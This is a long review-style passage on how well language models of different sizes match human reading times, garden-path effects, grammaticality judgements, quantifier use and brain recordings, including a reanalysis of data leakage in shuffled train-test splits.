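Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage to two kinds of memory, one for the training text and one for the text being processed. Developers have trained models such as Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion words, 150,000 times the 100 million that a child might encounter by the age of 12. Models also retain more of the text they are trained on than people retain of what they read or hear. Models can sometimes memorise a passage after a few exposures, and researchers have extracted long stretches of training text word for word.

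Oh and Linzen give the example *Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo*. A large model will predict *Tupelo*, but the word will surprise the many readers who never learned this fact or have forgotten it. They suspect that the same applies to idioms such as *spill the beans*, because a model trained on trillions of words has probably stored expressions from many more dialects and styles than any one person knows. Most of their evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. The errors on names fit the idea, but names are also rare, long and often split into several tokens, which could also explain the errors.

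A more direct test compares readers whose knowledge differs. In *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, Škrjanec and Demberg (2026) used eye-tracking data from 75 German students, 43 in biology and 32 in physics. Each read six passages from biology textbooks and six from physics textbooks. Students' total reading time per word was about 81 milliseconds shorter on passages from their own subject.

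Škrjanec and Demberg started with a German model the size of GPT-2 small. They trained one copy further on about 10.6 million words of biology text and another on about 6.5 million words of physics text, all from Wikipedia and a popular-science website. They then paired each student with the model trained on that student's subject, so a physics student was paired with the physics model even when reading about biology.

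Surprisals from models given some extra training in the reader's field predicted reading times significantly better than those from the original model. On late measures, they also did better than surprisals from models trained further on the subject of the passage. For example, when a physics student read a biology passage, the physics model's surprisals predicted these measures better, even though the biology model predicts the passage itself more accurately. On the first pass over a word, both kinds of models did about equally well.

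Too much extra training made the models fit reading times worse. When Škrjanec and Demberg updated all of a model's weights, the fit to first-pass times was best after 256 steps and the fit to late measures after about 1,000. The fit then declined, even though the models were still getting better at predicting passages in their own subject. Oh and Linzen interpret this decline as a sign of superhuman expertise, but Škrjanec and Demberg raise a simpler possibility. Perplexity on general Wikipedia text first fell and then rose during training, so the models were starting to forget ordinary German, which alone could worsen the fit. The early improvement is therefore good evidence that a model should know what its readers know, but the later decline is weaker evidence that knowing more makes the fit worse.

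### Perfect memory for the page

Transformers also differ in short-term memory from human readers, who forget most exact wording within a few sentences. For each new word, a mechanism called attention takes a weighted average of the model's representations of the earlier words. Every earlier word in the context window stays fully available, whether it occurred two words ago or ten thousand, and its influence fades only if the model has learned to give it less weight.

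Oh and Linzen point to experiments in which a passage appears twice. The second time, large models give its words probabilities close to 1. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and they don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered the passage word for word. Transformers also need a lot of training before they can copy this way, which is consistent with their fit to reading times declining only after billions of tokens. The same strong memory may be why models have less trouble than people with garden-path sentences and agreement errors.

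If perfect recall is the problem, weakening it should help. Kuribayashi and colleagues, in a 2022 study that Oh and Linzen cite, gave models only a few recent words and found that the fit improved. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) used a gentler method called ALiBi, which lowers the attention score of each earlier word in proportion to its distance:

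$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j)$$

The first term is the ordinary score, which measures how relevant word *j* is at position *i*. The second is the penalty, whose slope *m* differs between parts of the model. With *m* = 0.5, a word ten tokens back loses 5 points, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 150. Models trained this way fit reading times better than a standard Transformer, and mixing steep and shallow slopes was important to the gain.

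Later attempts to improve the fit by giving models humanlike memory were less successful. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained Transformers with and without fading memory on about as much text as a child might realistically encounter (*Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*). Fading memory made the models better at predicting words and at grammar tests, but their surprisals predicted reading times worse. Existing explanations for why better language models fit reading times worse could not account for this result.

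*Beyond Static and Linear* made the broadest comparison, testing several memory limits in small models with two or four layers. Bu, Yang and colleagues trained the models on 10 million, 100 million or 2 billion tokens and scored them on six English reading corpora. No limit fit significantly better than a standard Transformer at any combination of depth and training size. ALiBi fit better than the standard model in only two of the six combinations, both with four layers, and worse in every two-layer model. Windows of two, three or five tokens made the fit significantly worse in all six.

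Limits that depended on content rather than distance ranked first in five of the six settings, though their lead was never statistically significant. In one such limit, called the Forgetting Transformer, each word has a learned factor between 0 and 1, and an earlier word's weight is multiplied by the factors of the words that come after it. Some words therefore reduce access to earlier words more than others do. This resembles the theory that readers forget because similar words interfere with one another.

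These null results don't show whether forgetting would improve the fit of the largest models, which are already past the peak. The comparison included only small models, trained on at most two billion tokens, a range where better prediction still goes with better fit. Across these models, lower perplexity was strongly associated with better fit (r = −0.92), so a limit that makes one of them predict worse would be expected to make it fit worse too.

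*STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) measured reading times for sentences built to strain memory, in which a subject and its verb were zero, four or nine words apart. Within a model family, larger models did not predict reading times at the verb any better, and the largest did worse than smaller ones. At a distance of nine words, a Mamba model with 130 million parameters outperformed larger attention-based models, with a correlation of 0.41. Mamba compresses earlier text into a summary of fixed size, so it can't look back at each word. This one result favours the idea that limited memory helps a model fit reading times. However, Michaelov and Levy note that in earlier comparisons on ordinary text, model design had no observed effect on the decline in fit among larger models.

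### Too much confidence

A model can also be overconfident in its predictions. It is well calibrated if, for example, the words it gives a 30% probability turn out to be correct 30% of the time. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, tested whether poor calibration explained why large models fit reading times poorly. They found that it didn't, since among the four GPT-2 models, the larger ones were generally better calibrated.

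They then deliberately made the models less confident. A language model gives each token *v* a score *z*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number *T* first:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The tokens keep the same ranking by probability, but their surprisals change by different amounts, so changing the regression's slope can't undo the effect. Take a word with a probability of 0.8 and a surprisal of 0.32 bits. If four other words share the remaining probability equally, a temperature of 2.5 raises its surprisal to 1.21 bits. If one other word has all of the remaining probability, the surprisal rises only to 0.65 bits.

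Temperatures between 2.5 and 3.25 gave the best fit. The gain from surprisal rose by 14 to 24% on the Brown corpus, 23 to 43% on Dundee and 60 to 89% on Natural Stories. These are best-case figures because Liu and colleagues chose each temperature for its fit to the reading times. The largest GPT-2 benefited most, with the 89% gain on Natural Stories. The difference between sizes shrank, but the smaller models still fit better. The temperature that best fit the reading times also made GPT-2 small's next-word probabilities much less accurate, raising its calibration error on Dundee from about 1.6% to 28.7%.

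Temperature scaling improved the fit a lot for names, as the error analysis would suggest, but most of the improvement came from words that the models split into several tokens. Scaling tends to raise the surprisal of each token, and the increases add up across the word, so over 90% of these words ended up with higher surprisal. A high temperature may simply add a penalty to long, rare words. Liu and colleagues suggest retraining GPT-2 with a vocabulary that contains every word in the reading corpora as a single token, then checking whether scaling still helps. Until someone does this, the benefit of temperature scaling is better evidence that the models give long, rare words too little surprisal than that readers' expectations are generally flatter than the models'.

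### Readers who use simple statistics

Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. On their account, large models fit worse because their predictions follow those statistics less closely.

They argue that a prediction based on the whole passage would often arrive too late to affect the eyes, but one based on the last word or two could arrive in time. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word on the first pass, and the eyes need 110 to 150 milliseconds to prepare a movement. Readers therefore decide to leave a word at most about 450 milliseconds after their eyes landed on the one before it. Brain recordings suggest that at that point the brain is still retrieving the previous word's meaning and has not yet fitted it into the sentence.

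Michaelov and Levy first calculated surprisals directly from word counts in six text collections, which ranged from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. On Provo, surprisals based on single-word frequency and two-word sequences (bigrams) correlated most strongly with reading times. The correlations weakened with each extra word of context. Larger collections did not weaken the correlations for single words and bigrams, but they tended to weaken them for sequences of three words or more.

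They then compared three families of neural models at many points in training: Pythia, Gemstone (a set of 22 models) and an open copy of GPT-2. At each point they measured how closely a model's surprisals matched bigram surprisals and how well they correlated with reading times. On both Provo and GECO, the versions with the most bigram-like surprisals also correlated best with first-pass times. The correlation between similarity to bigrams and fit to reading times was 0.97 to 0.99 in every family.

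Those figures are impressive, but it is easy to read too much into them. Both measures rise and then fall during training, so anything else that peaked at about the same time would produce a similar correlation. The best neural models also correlated slightly better with reading times than the raw counts did, so they must capture something the counts don't. Michaelov and Levy don't claim that readers use only short sequences, and their argument is mainly about the first pass.

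*The Depth of a Prediction* describes a 2025 analysis that extracted predictions from every layer of 30 models. Intermediate layers fit self-paced reading and first-pass times better than the final layer, and faster reading measures matched earlier layers. This would be expected if quick eye movements depended on unfinished predictions. But the analysis picked the best layer for each dataset and scored it on the same data, which favours the intermediate layers because there are more of them to choose from.

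### Do the explanations compete?

The word-frequency account and the two memory accounts are largely compatible. The frequency account identifies the words whose reading times the models fit badly, and the memory accounts explain how the models predict those words so well. The test with shortened contexts shows that both kinds of memory matter, since larger models got worse by a larger amount when distant words were removed, and still had an advantage with only nine tokens of context. The evidence for excess knowledge is the stronger of the two, because Škrjanec and Demberg changed what a model knew and the fit to particular readers improved. Changing how models remember the text they are reading has had mixed results.

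Under the n-gram account, readers depend on short sequences, so even a model with human-like knowledge should fit worse once it uses long contexts well. If the largest models instead fit worse because they know things readers don't, that model should fit well. The evidence is mixed. In Liu and Mei's comparison, volunteers' guesses in the cloze task, which draw on everything they have read so far, predicted eye movements in Provo better than any language model. That is hard to explain if readers use only the previous word or two. On the other hand, matching a model to a student's subject rather than the passage's improved the fit only on late measures.

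A compromise is plausible, in which simple statistics drive the first pass and knowledge and memory affect rereading. It would also fit de Varda and Marelli's finding that larger models did worse on early measures and better on late ones. But it does not explain why the decline also appears in English go-past times, which include time spent looking back at earlier words.

None of these explanations accounts for the Chinese results. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models fit reading times better for a detective novel and worse for encyclopedia-style articles. Oh and colleagues expected their frequency account to hold in other languages if the models were large enough and had enough training. Perhaps the Chinese models, trained on 30 billion tokens, had not reached the point where rare words in a difficult novel become too easy to predict.

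### Models with human-like memory

Oh and Linzen want researchers to build models that are less superhuman, starting with the training data. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, already invites teams to train models on 100 million words or fewer, about 40% of them transcribed speech to children or text written for them. Such models learn grammar well, but nobody has yet shown that they avoid both kinds of excess memory. People also learn from sight and touch, so a model trained only on the amount of text a child encounters may learn too little about everyday facts, such as the colour of bananas, and still memorise too much about people such as Elvis.

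Changing the training goal is another option. Standard training rewards a model only for predicting the exact next word, so a model that has stored the fact will put nearly all its probability on *Tupelo*, while a reader who doesn't know the answer expects only a city. Oh and Linzen suggest rewarding predictions that are close in meaning, and representing each word with fewer numbers to leave less room for details about each city. Researchers could also edit a trained model to remove facts that most readers don't know.

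For short-term memory, they recommend forms of forgetting that depend on more than distance and word frequency. Models could forget whole phrases at once, or have a bottleneck that makes similar words interfere with one another. Recurrent networks would forget without any added rule because they compress everything they have read into a fixed-size summary.

Ordinary stories and news articles mix these effects together, so building better models will require tests that separate them. Researchers could time people as they read sentences about real people and places, then ask which of the facts they already knew. If excess knowledge is the cause of the poor fit, large models should fit well for readers who knew the fact and badly for those who didn't. Another experiment could have people read texts that mention a list of items and return to it later, varying the list's length and the amount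 of text in between. That would measure how quickly readers forget, and so how much forgetting a model needs.

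## Do more capable models make the judgements and errors that people make?

An average over thousands of ordinary words can hide large mismatches between models and people on the few sentences that readers find difficult. Psychologists have collected such sentences for decades. Because people's difficulties with them are well known, testing a model on them also shows whether it has more or less trouble than people do.

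A model can differ from people by making errors they don't make or by avoiding errors they do make. Suppose people wrongly accept 30% of a set of ungrammatical sentences. A model that accepts 60% and a model that accepts none are both 30 percentage points away from human behaviour, but a benchmark gives the first 40% and the second 100% because it checks answers against a key. That scoring suits most users, who want a tool that makes no mistakes. A researcher who wants a model of human processing has to mark both down equally, since the model should also explain people's mistakes. Oh and Linzen likewise say that superhuman prediction is harmless or even desirable in many applications, but not in a cognitive model. A benchmark score can therefore keep rising after a model has matched people, even as its behaviour becomes less like theirs.

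### Garden-path sentences

*The girl fed the lamb remained calm* is grammatical, though few readers see that at first. They assume that the girl is feeding the lamb, and then *remained* makes no sense. In fact, someone fed the lamb to the girl. Sentences like this, in which a later word rules out the structure readers first assumed, are called garden-path sentences. To measure how much these sentences slow readers down, researchers time people on that later word and the next word or two, then subtract the time for the same words in an unambiguous version, *The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm*.

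*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) illustrates the mismatch with a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which 2,000 people read such sentences one word at a time. For sentences like the one about the girl, readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on the three critical words in the ambiguous version, and GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher. In ordinary sentences, each bit slowed readers by about 2 milliseconds, so GPT-2's surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

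Larger models do worse at predicting how much garden-path sentences slow readers down. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) compared three sizes of GPT-2 in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. The smallest came closest to people, but even it predicted only 7 to 19% of the slowdown on the word after the correcting one, depending on the type of sentence. In the widest test, *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people and calculated 409 sets of surprisals, including some from eight sizes of Pythia at 19 points in training. Models with more parameters and more training consistently predicted smaller garden-path effects.

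Eye tracking also shows where readers spend the missing time. The table gives the extra difficulty that ambiguity caused at the word that resolved it, averaged over three types of garden-path sentence.

| Measure | People | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word, when the eyes then move forward | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| How often the eyes go back | +92% | +8% |
| Time on the word, when the eyes then go back | +51 ms | +6 ms |
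| Time until the eyes get past the word, when they go back first | +313 ms | +29 ms |

When people read on without going back to earlier words, surprisal predicts quite well how much the ambiguity slows them. It fails when they go back. A different formula for turning surprisal into reading time wouldn't help, because reading times can differ greatly between words with similar surprisal. Timkey and colleagues compared words to which GPT-2 gave a surprisal between 12 and 15 bits. When readers went back, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past such words in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences.

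One explanation is that readers notice when their interpretation has failed and repair it, a process separate from prediction. Another is that surprisal theory is right but the models have the wrong probabilities, perhaps because they can track more interpretations at once than people can. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested the second idea with 20 models that build explicit grammatical trees, limiting them to between 1 and 1,000 trees at a time. Limits of two to ten trees gave the largest garden-path effects, but the predictions were still far too small, even when the researchers deleted every tree with the correct interpretation. The tight limits also made the models fit ordinary sentences worse.

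Other attempts have kept prediction but changed what the models predict. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, calculated the predictability of the grammatical structure and weighted it separately from that of the word itself. This produced larger effects, but they were still much smaller than in people. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from changes in readers' beliefs about the structure, regardless of the particular words.

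Yoshida and colleagues have the best evidence that surprisal could still be enough. They trained GPT-2 further on people's reading times for garden-path sentences, then tested it on sentences with different verbs. After this training, the smallest model captured 73 to 83% of the slowdown, and it fit reading times better on three collections of ordinary text. People also slow down at *attacked* in *the reporter that the senator attacked*, compared with *the reporter that attacked the senator*. The same method captured at most 22% of that effect, so it can't reproduce just any pattern of reading times.

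This shows that one set of probabilities can match both kinds of reading, but not that readers' own expectations resemble those probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues worry that surprisal theory can't be refuted if researchers may train a model on the effect the theory is supposed to explain. Their data came from self-paced reading, in which people can't go back, so the result doesn't address the mismatch in rereading. The model became more human-like by becoming worse at prediction, with its perplexity on Natural Stories rising from 53 to 80.

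### Deeply embedded sentences

In *The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt*, the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Readers often can't work out who ate what, and they slow down at *ate*. Oh and Linzen report that language models' probabilities don't predict this slowdown. The mismatch shrank when researchers reduced the influence of common words, which people are likely to forget.

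Tests comparing the accuracy of models and people have given opposite results depending on the instructions the models received. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) recounts a dispute over whether models can match verbs to their subjects in nested sentences. In a 2022 study, Lakretz and colleagues found that Transformers were nearly perfect on short nested sentences but below chance on long ones, which suggested that they did worse than people. Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that people get instructions in such experiments, whereas these models had received none. With two example sentences in the prompt, the larger of Lampinen's two models was more accurate than people on almost all the structures. With eight examples, both models improved significantly.

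Choosing the right verb form doesn't prove that a model understands who did what. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) introduced CenterBench, a set of 360 embedded sentences and 9,720 comprehension questions. It pairs plausible sentences with implausible ones because a model can answer questions about a dog chasing a cat from general knowledge, without analysing the grammar. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were more accurate than others. But their steps included choosing the plausible event over the one the sentence described, or refusing to report an implausible one, which scoring only the final answers would not reveal.

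### Agreement attraction

In *The keys on the table is rusty*, the verb should be *are*, because the subject is *keys*. But people sometimes accept the sentence because *table* is singular and closer to the verb. This error is called agreement attraction. Oh and Linzen report that Transformers make far fewer such errors than people, and they take this as a sign that similar words interfere less in the models' memory.

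Distracting nouns still affect the models, however. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) treated each model like a participant in a human experiment. When the distracting noun was in a phrase like *on the table*, the models reliably showed the same attraction as people, in the same kind of sentence. Model size made little difference. This is compatible with a lower error rate, because a distracting noun can shift a model's probabilities in the human direction without causing a mistake. The paper also found effects that, as far as its authors know, nobody has observed in people. A model that makes errors people don't make falls short of them, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

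Models and people can also make the same errors for different reasons. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tracked agreement errors during training and found that models struggle with some complex structures that people also find difficult. It suggests that the models rely on specific patterns and rules of thumb instead of a general rule of agreement.

### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

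Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) asked three chatbots "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The chatbots were Google's Bard (137 billion parameters), ChatGPT-3.5 (175 billion) and ChatGPT-4 (1.5 trillion, by the paper's figure). They were asked ten times about each of 40 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. The sentences covered four constructions that had been hard for earlier models, including deep embedding and odd comparisons such as *Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did*. The researchers compared the chatbots' answers with judgements of the same sentences from 80 people.

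ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. Its whole advantage came from the grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5%. On the ungrammatical ones it scored about 67%, which was worse than people, while the other two chatbots did no better than chance. When asked the same question again, ChatGPT-4 changed its answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people.

Size helped, but not steadily, since Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 performed about equally well. The three chatbots come from two companies and differ in much more than size, and Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that Bard and ChatGPT-4 may have been trained on the test sentences, which were already online. The difference in stability is small and partly due to the chatbots' settings, which normally add some randomness to their choice of words. When Dentella and colleagues counted only the most frequent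 answer to each sentence, ChatGPT-4 and people no longer differed significantly in accuracy.

All the chatbot answers date from 2023, and no later study is a true repeat, because each changed the test as well as the models. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 rate 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences. GPT-4 scored 100% on two English constructions and 83% on a third, in which two joined clauses share a missing phrase. It scored only 29% on the Norwegian version of the third. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) is closer in design. It compared the accuracy and stability of GPT-4o and Grok-3 with those of 40 native speakers in each of 12 languages, but its questions were about meaning instead of grammar. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Grok-3 from early 2025, so these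 results may understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

Many researchers test grammar without asking models for judgements. They take pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and check whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Dentella and colleagues object that a probability isn't a judgement, and that a test of human-like language should give models the same task as people. But asking for judgements may miss rules that a model has learned and can't report. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) notes that models often write fluently but struggle to judge grammar explicitly, and that the gap is wider in smaller models. In *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French built from such sentence pairs, accuracy rose towards the human level with the logarithm of model size, for models of up to about 72 billion parameters. So larger models are mostly catching up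 with people on basic grammar.

### *Few* and *most*

A well-known case of larger models apparently doing worse involves quantifiers, words such as *few* and *most*. In 2022, Michaelov and Bergen tested models on 960 sentences from an experiment that had recorded people's brain responses. The sentences combined 120 phrases with different quantifiers and endings, such as *Most postmen carry mail* and *Few postmen carry oil*. They reasoned that a model that understood the quantifiers should give *mail* a higher probability than *oil* after *Most postmen carry*, and the reverse after *Few postmen carry*. Larger models did better with *most* but worse with *few*.

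Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same probabilities, from models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. When Gupta removed the quantifier from the sentences, the curves were almost the same. The test had therefore mainly measured how strongly each model associated postmen with mail. This association is stronger in larger models, so they chose *mail* more often whatever quantifier came first.

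Gupta then kept the final word the same and changed only the quantifier. *Mail*, for example, should be less likely after *few* than after *most*. Larger models passed this test more often, but the best score, from the largest GPT-3, was only about 61%. A second test compared each quantifier with no quantifier. Performance on *few* improved with size, while performance on *most* got worse. The decline on *most* is weak evidence that comprehension got worse, because *Postmen carry mail* already describes what postmen generally do, so adding *most* should hardly change what a reader expects.

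The original test's standard for success is also questionable. Gupta notes that, in the brain experiment, people weren't very good at using quantifiers as they read and still tended to favour the typical word after *few*. A model that always preferred *oil* after *Few postmen carry* would have earned a perfect score for comprehension while behaving less like a human reader.

Newer models show a different mismatch. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and models choose quantifiers to describe proportions of objects. OpenAI's o4-mini ordered *a few*, *some*, *many* and *most* as people did. But people in every language tested mainly used *most* for proportions of 91 to 100%, while o4-mini and another model, GLM-4.6V, mainly used it for proportions between 51 and 70%. The dictionary meaning of *most* is anything over half, so the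 models' choices would count as correct on a test with an answer key.

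## Do models that predict words better also predict brain activity better?

For several years, the evidence from brain recordings seemed simpler than the evidence from reading times. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models on three sets of recordings and reported that the better a model predicted the next word, the better its features predicted brain activity. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same recordings and found that this result depended on how the earlier team had chosen its test data. Idan Blank, whose earlier experiment supplied one of the datasets, co-wrote both papers.

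### The original comparison

All three datasets record activity in the language network, but they differ in almost everything else.

| Dataset | People | What they read or heard | Recording | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 10 | 627 sentences in 168 short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI | 0.32 |
| Sentences | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences, one word at a time | ECoG | 0.17 |
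| Stories | 5 | 8 spoken stories of about five minutes each | fMRI | 0.20 |

The simplest of the 43 models were static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. The rest were contextual models, whose features for a word depend on the words around it. A few of these were recurrent networks and most were Transformers. Unidirectional Transformers, such as GPT-2, learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Bidirectional Transformers, such as BERT, learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides.

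Schrimpf and colleagues fitted a regression from each model's features to the brain responses in 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%. They did this five times, holding out a different 20% each time. They divided the correlation between predicted and actual responses by the noise ceiling and used the score from each model's best layer. To measure next-word prediction, they left the models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their features to choose the next word of Wikipedia articles from 50,000 candidates. This gave a perplexity even for models like BERT, which don't normally predict the next word.

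GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, did best overall. It came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and reached 32% on the stories. Because the ceilings are low, the raw correlations are modest, at about 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.06 for the stories. Across models, next-word prediction correlated with brain score at r = 0.44. The correlation was significant for the passages and the stories but not for the sentences. Scores on GLUE, a set of language tests that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain score. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as strong evidence that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimised for prediction.

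Schrimpf and colleagues also reported that models that predicted the next word better were better at predicting reading times in the Natural Stories corpus (r = 0.67). Oh and Schuler later found the opposite for GPT-2 models of increasing size on the same corpus. But Schrimpf and colleagues predicted reading times from all the features in a model's last layer, which can carry information about a word's length or frequency, whereas Oh and Schuler used only each word's surprisal.

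Most surprisingly, untrained models also predicted brain activity. GPT-2 XL with random weights averaged about 51% of the noise ceiling across the three datasets, and models that scored well before training tended to score well after it (r = 0.74). Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the Transformer design itself might resemble the structure of the human brain, with training corresponding to learning in childhood. In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which parts of the design were responsible. Other researchers also adopted the idea about prediction. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) started from the premise that the match between models and brains depends mainly on a model's ability to predict words.

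### How shuffled splits leak

Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, so a regression could score well by learning slow drift in the brain signal from the sentences next to a test sentence. The passage data had been filtered to remove changes that take longer than 200 seconds, but a passage of four sentences lasts only about half a minute, so plenty of drift slow enough to span a passage remained.

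Suppose one voxel's signal happens to drift high while a person reads a passage about turtles and low during a passage about bridges. In this invented example, its responses to the four turtle sentences are 2.3, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9, and its responses to the four bridge sentences are −2.1, −1.7, −2.2 and −1.9. A shuffled split might put the third turtle sentence and the second bridge sentence in the test set. A regression that averages the responses to the remaining sentences of each passage will predict 2.0 and −2.1. These predictions are close to the true values of 2.1 and −1.7, but entirely because of the drift.

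A contiguous split would hold out the whole turtle passage, so the regression would have no responses from that half-minute to indicate whether the signal was high or low. To do better than a constant guess, it would have to use a relationship between sentences and brain responses that also held for other passages.

The leak can easily inflate language models' scores because the models receive the earlier sentences of a passage as context, which gives neighbouring sentences similar features. A regression can use that similarity to identify the passage. Schrimpf and colleagues had checked for a different leak by measuring how many words and phrases the training and test sets shared, and found little overlap. That check can't detect a leak through time.

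### A control model with no language in it

To find out how much the leak mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a control model that represents only which stimuli were close together in time. They gave each sentence in the passage dataset its own feature, then blurred the values so that each sentence also had smaller values on its neighbours' features. In a four-sentence passage, for example, the second sentence might have the values 0.6, 1, 0.6 and 0.1 on that passage's four features, and zero on the features of every other passage. They did the same for the words within each sentence of the ECoG dataset and the two-second chunks within each story.

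With shuffled splits, this control matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. GPT-2 XL was never significantly better, even after Hadidi and colleagues replaced the original unpenalised regression with ridge regression, which usually helps models with many features. With contiguous splits, the control scored zero because the features of a held-out passage are zero for every sentence in the training data. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but stayed significantly above zero.

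Two models can score equally well by predicting different parts of the brain's activity, so Hadidi and colleagues also measured the overlap. They fitted one regression on the control's features and another on the control's and GPT-2 XL's features together, and calculated

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{control}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT-2 XL}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

where each *R²* is the share of variance explained in the test data. If GPT-2 XL explains 3% of the variance alone, the control explains 2.5% and the two together explain 3.1%, then GPT-2 XL adds 0.6 points to the control. That is a fifth of its own 3%, so the control accounts for the other 80%. With shuffled splits, the real figure was over 80% for the passages, over 50% for the sentences and nearly 100% for the stories. The lower figure for the sentences may reflect the recording method, since ECoG signals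 change faster than fMRI signals.

Some of what the control predicts is probably a response to language, because sentences in a passage resemble each other in meaning as well as in timing. But a shuffled split of these datasets can't separate that response from the effect of timing, and we can't learn anything about how the brain processes words from a model that contains none.

The split also changed which layers of GPT-2 XL matched the brain best. For the passages, early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, and middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between shuffled and contiguous scores was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues extracted the features. This matters because most studies that used shuffled splits on these datasets reported only the best layer.

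### What happened to the link with next-word prediction

Hadidi and colleagues then repeated the 2021 comparison with contiguous splits. They used 36 of the original models and the perplexities Schrimpf and colleagues had published, so only the brain scores changed. Next-word prediction still correlated with brain score in all three datasets across all 36 models. When they left out the static word vectors, the correlation was no longer significant in any dataset.

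Only two of the 36 models were static, but two can be enough to create an upward trend across the whole set. Static vectors predict the next word very poorly because they ignore everything before the current one, and they also predict brain activity worse than contextual models do. On a graph, they sit far from the 34 contextual models, so a line through all 36 points slopes upwards even if the contextual models alone show no trend. The comparison therefore supports only the narrower claim that models which use context predict brain activity better than models which don't. It gives no good reason to expect that contextual models which predict words better will also predict brain activity better.

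Hadidi and colleagues used a one-sided test on 34 models, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.29 to be significant. They could have missed a weak link, but a correlation as strong as the original 0.44 would have been significant. When they tested unidirectional and bidirectional models separately, they found only one significant correlation, for unidirectional models on the passages with one method of extracting features (p = 0.022). One such result is not surprising given how many combinations they tried.

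Schrimpf and colleagues also reported in 2021 that models which scored well on one dataset tended to score well on the others, and they took this as a sign that the scores reflected something general about the models. Hadidi and colleagues found a significant correlation between datasets in every test when they used shuffled splits, but in only one of nine when they used contiguous splits and no static vectors. The leak would produce this pattern, since a model whose features are similar for neighbouring sentences would have an advantage in every dataset.

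### Choosing the features for a sentence

The 2021 paper had singled out unidirectional Transformers as the most brain-like class of model. Part of their lead came from the choice of pooling method, which is how researchers reduce a model's separate lists of features for each token to one list per sentence. They have to do this because the passage dataset has only one brain response per sentence. They can keep only the last token's features, average the features of all the tokens, or add them up. Schrimpf and colleagues kept the last token, which in this dataset is always the full stop.

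This probably suits unidirectional models because only the full stop's features can draw on the entire sentence. In a bidirectional model, every token's features can, so there is no particular reason for the full stop to summarise the sentence. Hadidi and colleagues compared each unidirectional Transformer with each bidirectional one on the passages, using contiguous splits. The unidirectional model was significantly better in 51.1% of the comparisons with the last token, but in under 10% with averaging, adding, or whichever method suited each model best.

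Shuffled splits also favoured the unidirectional models, whatever the pooling method. After Hadidi and colleagues corrected both the splits and the pooling method, unidirectional Transformers no longer consistently beat bidirectional ones or RWKV, a modern family of recurrent networks.

Keeping only the last token also discards information in story experiments, where several words fall within each scan. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) used *LITcoder*, their software library for building encoding models, to test four ways of combining tokens with GPT-2 small on three sets of story recordings. Using only the last token gave the lowest scores on all three. The other methods, which use every token in the scan, scored similarly to one another.

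### Position, word rate and word meaning

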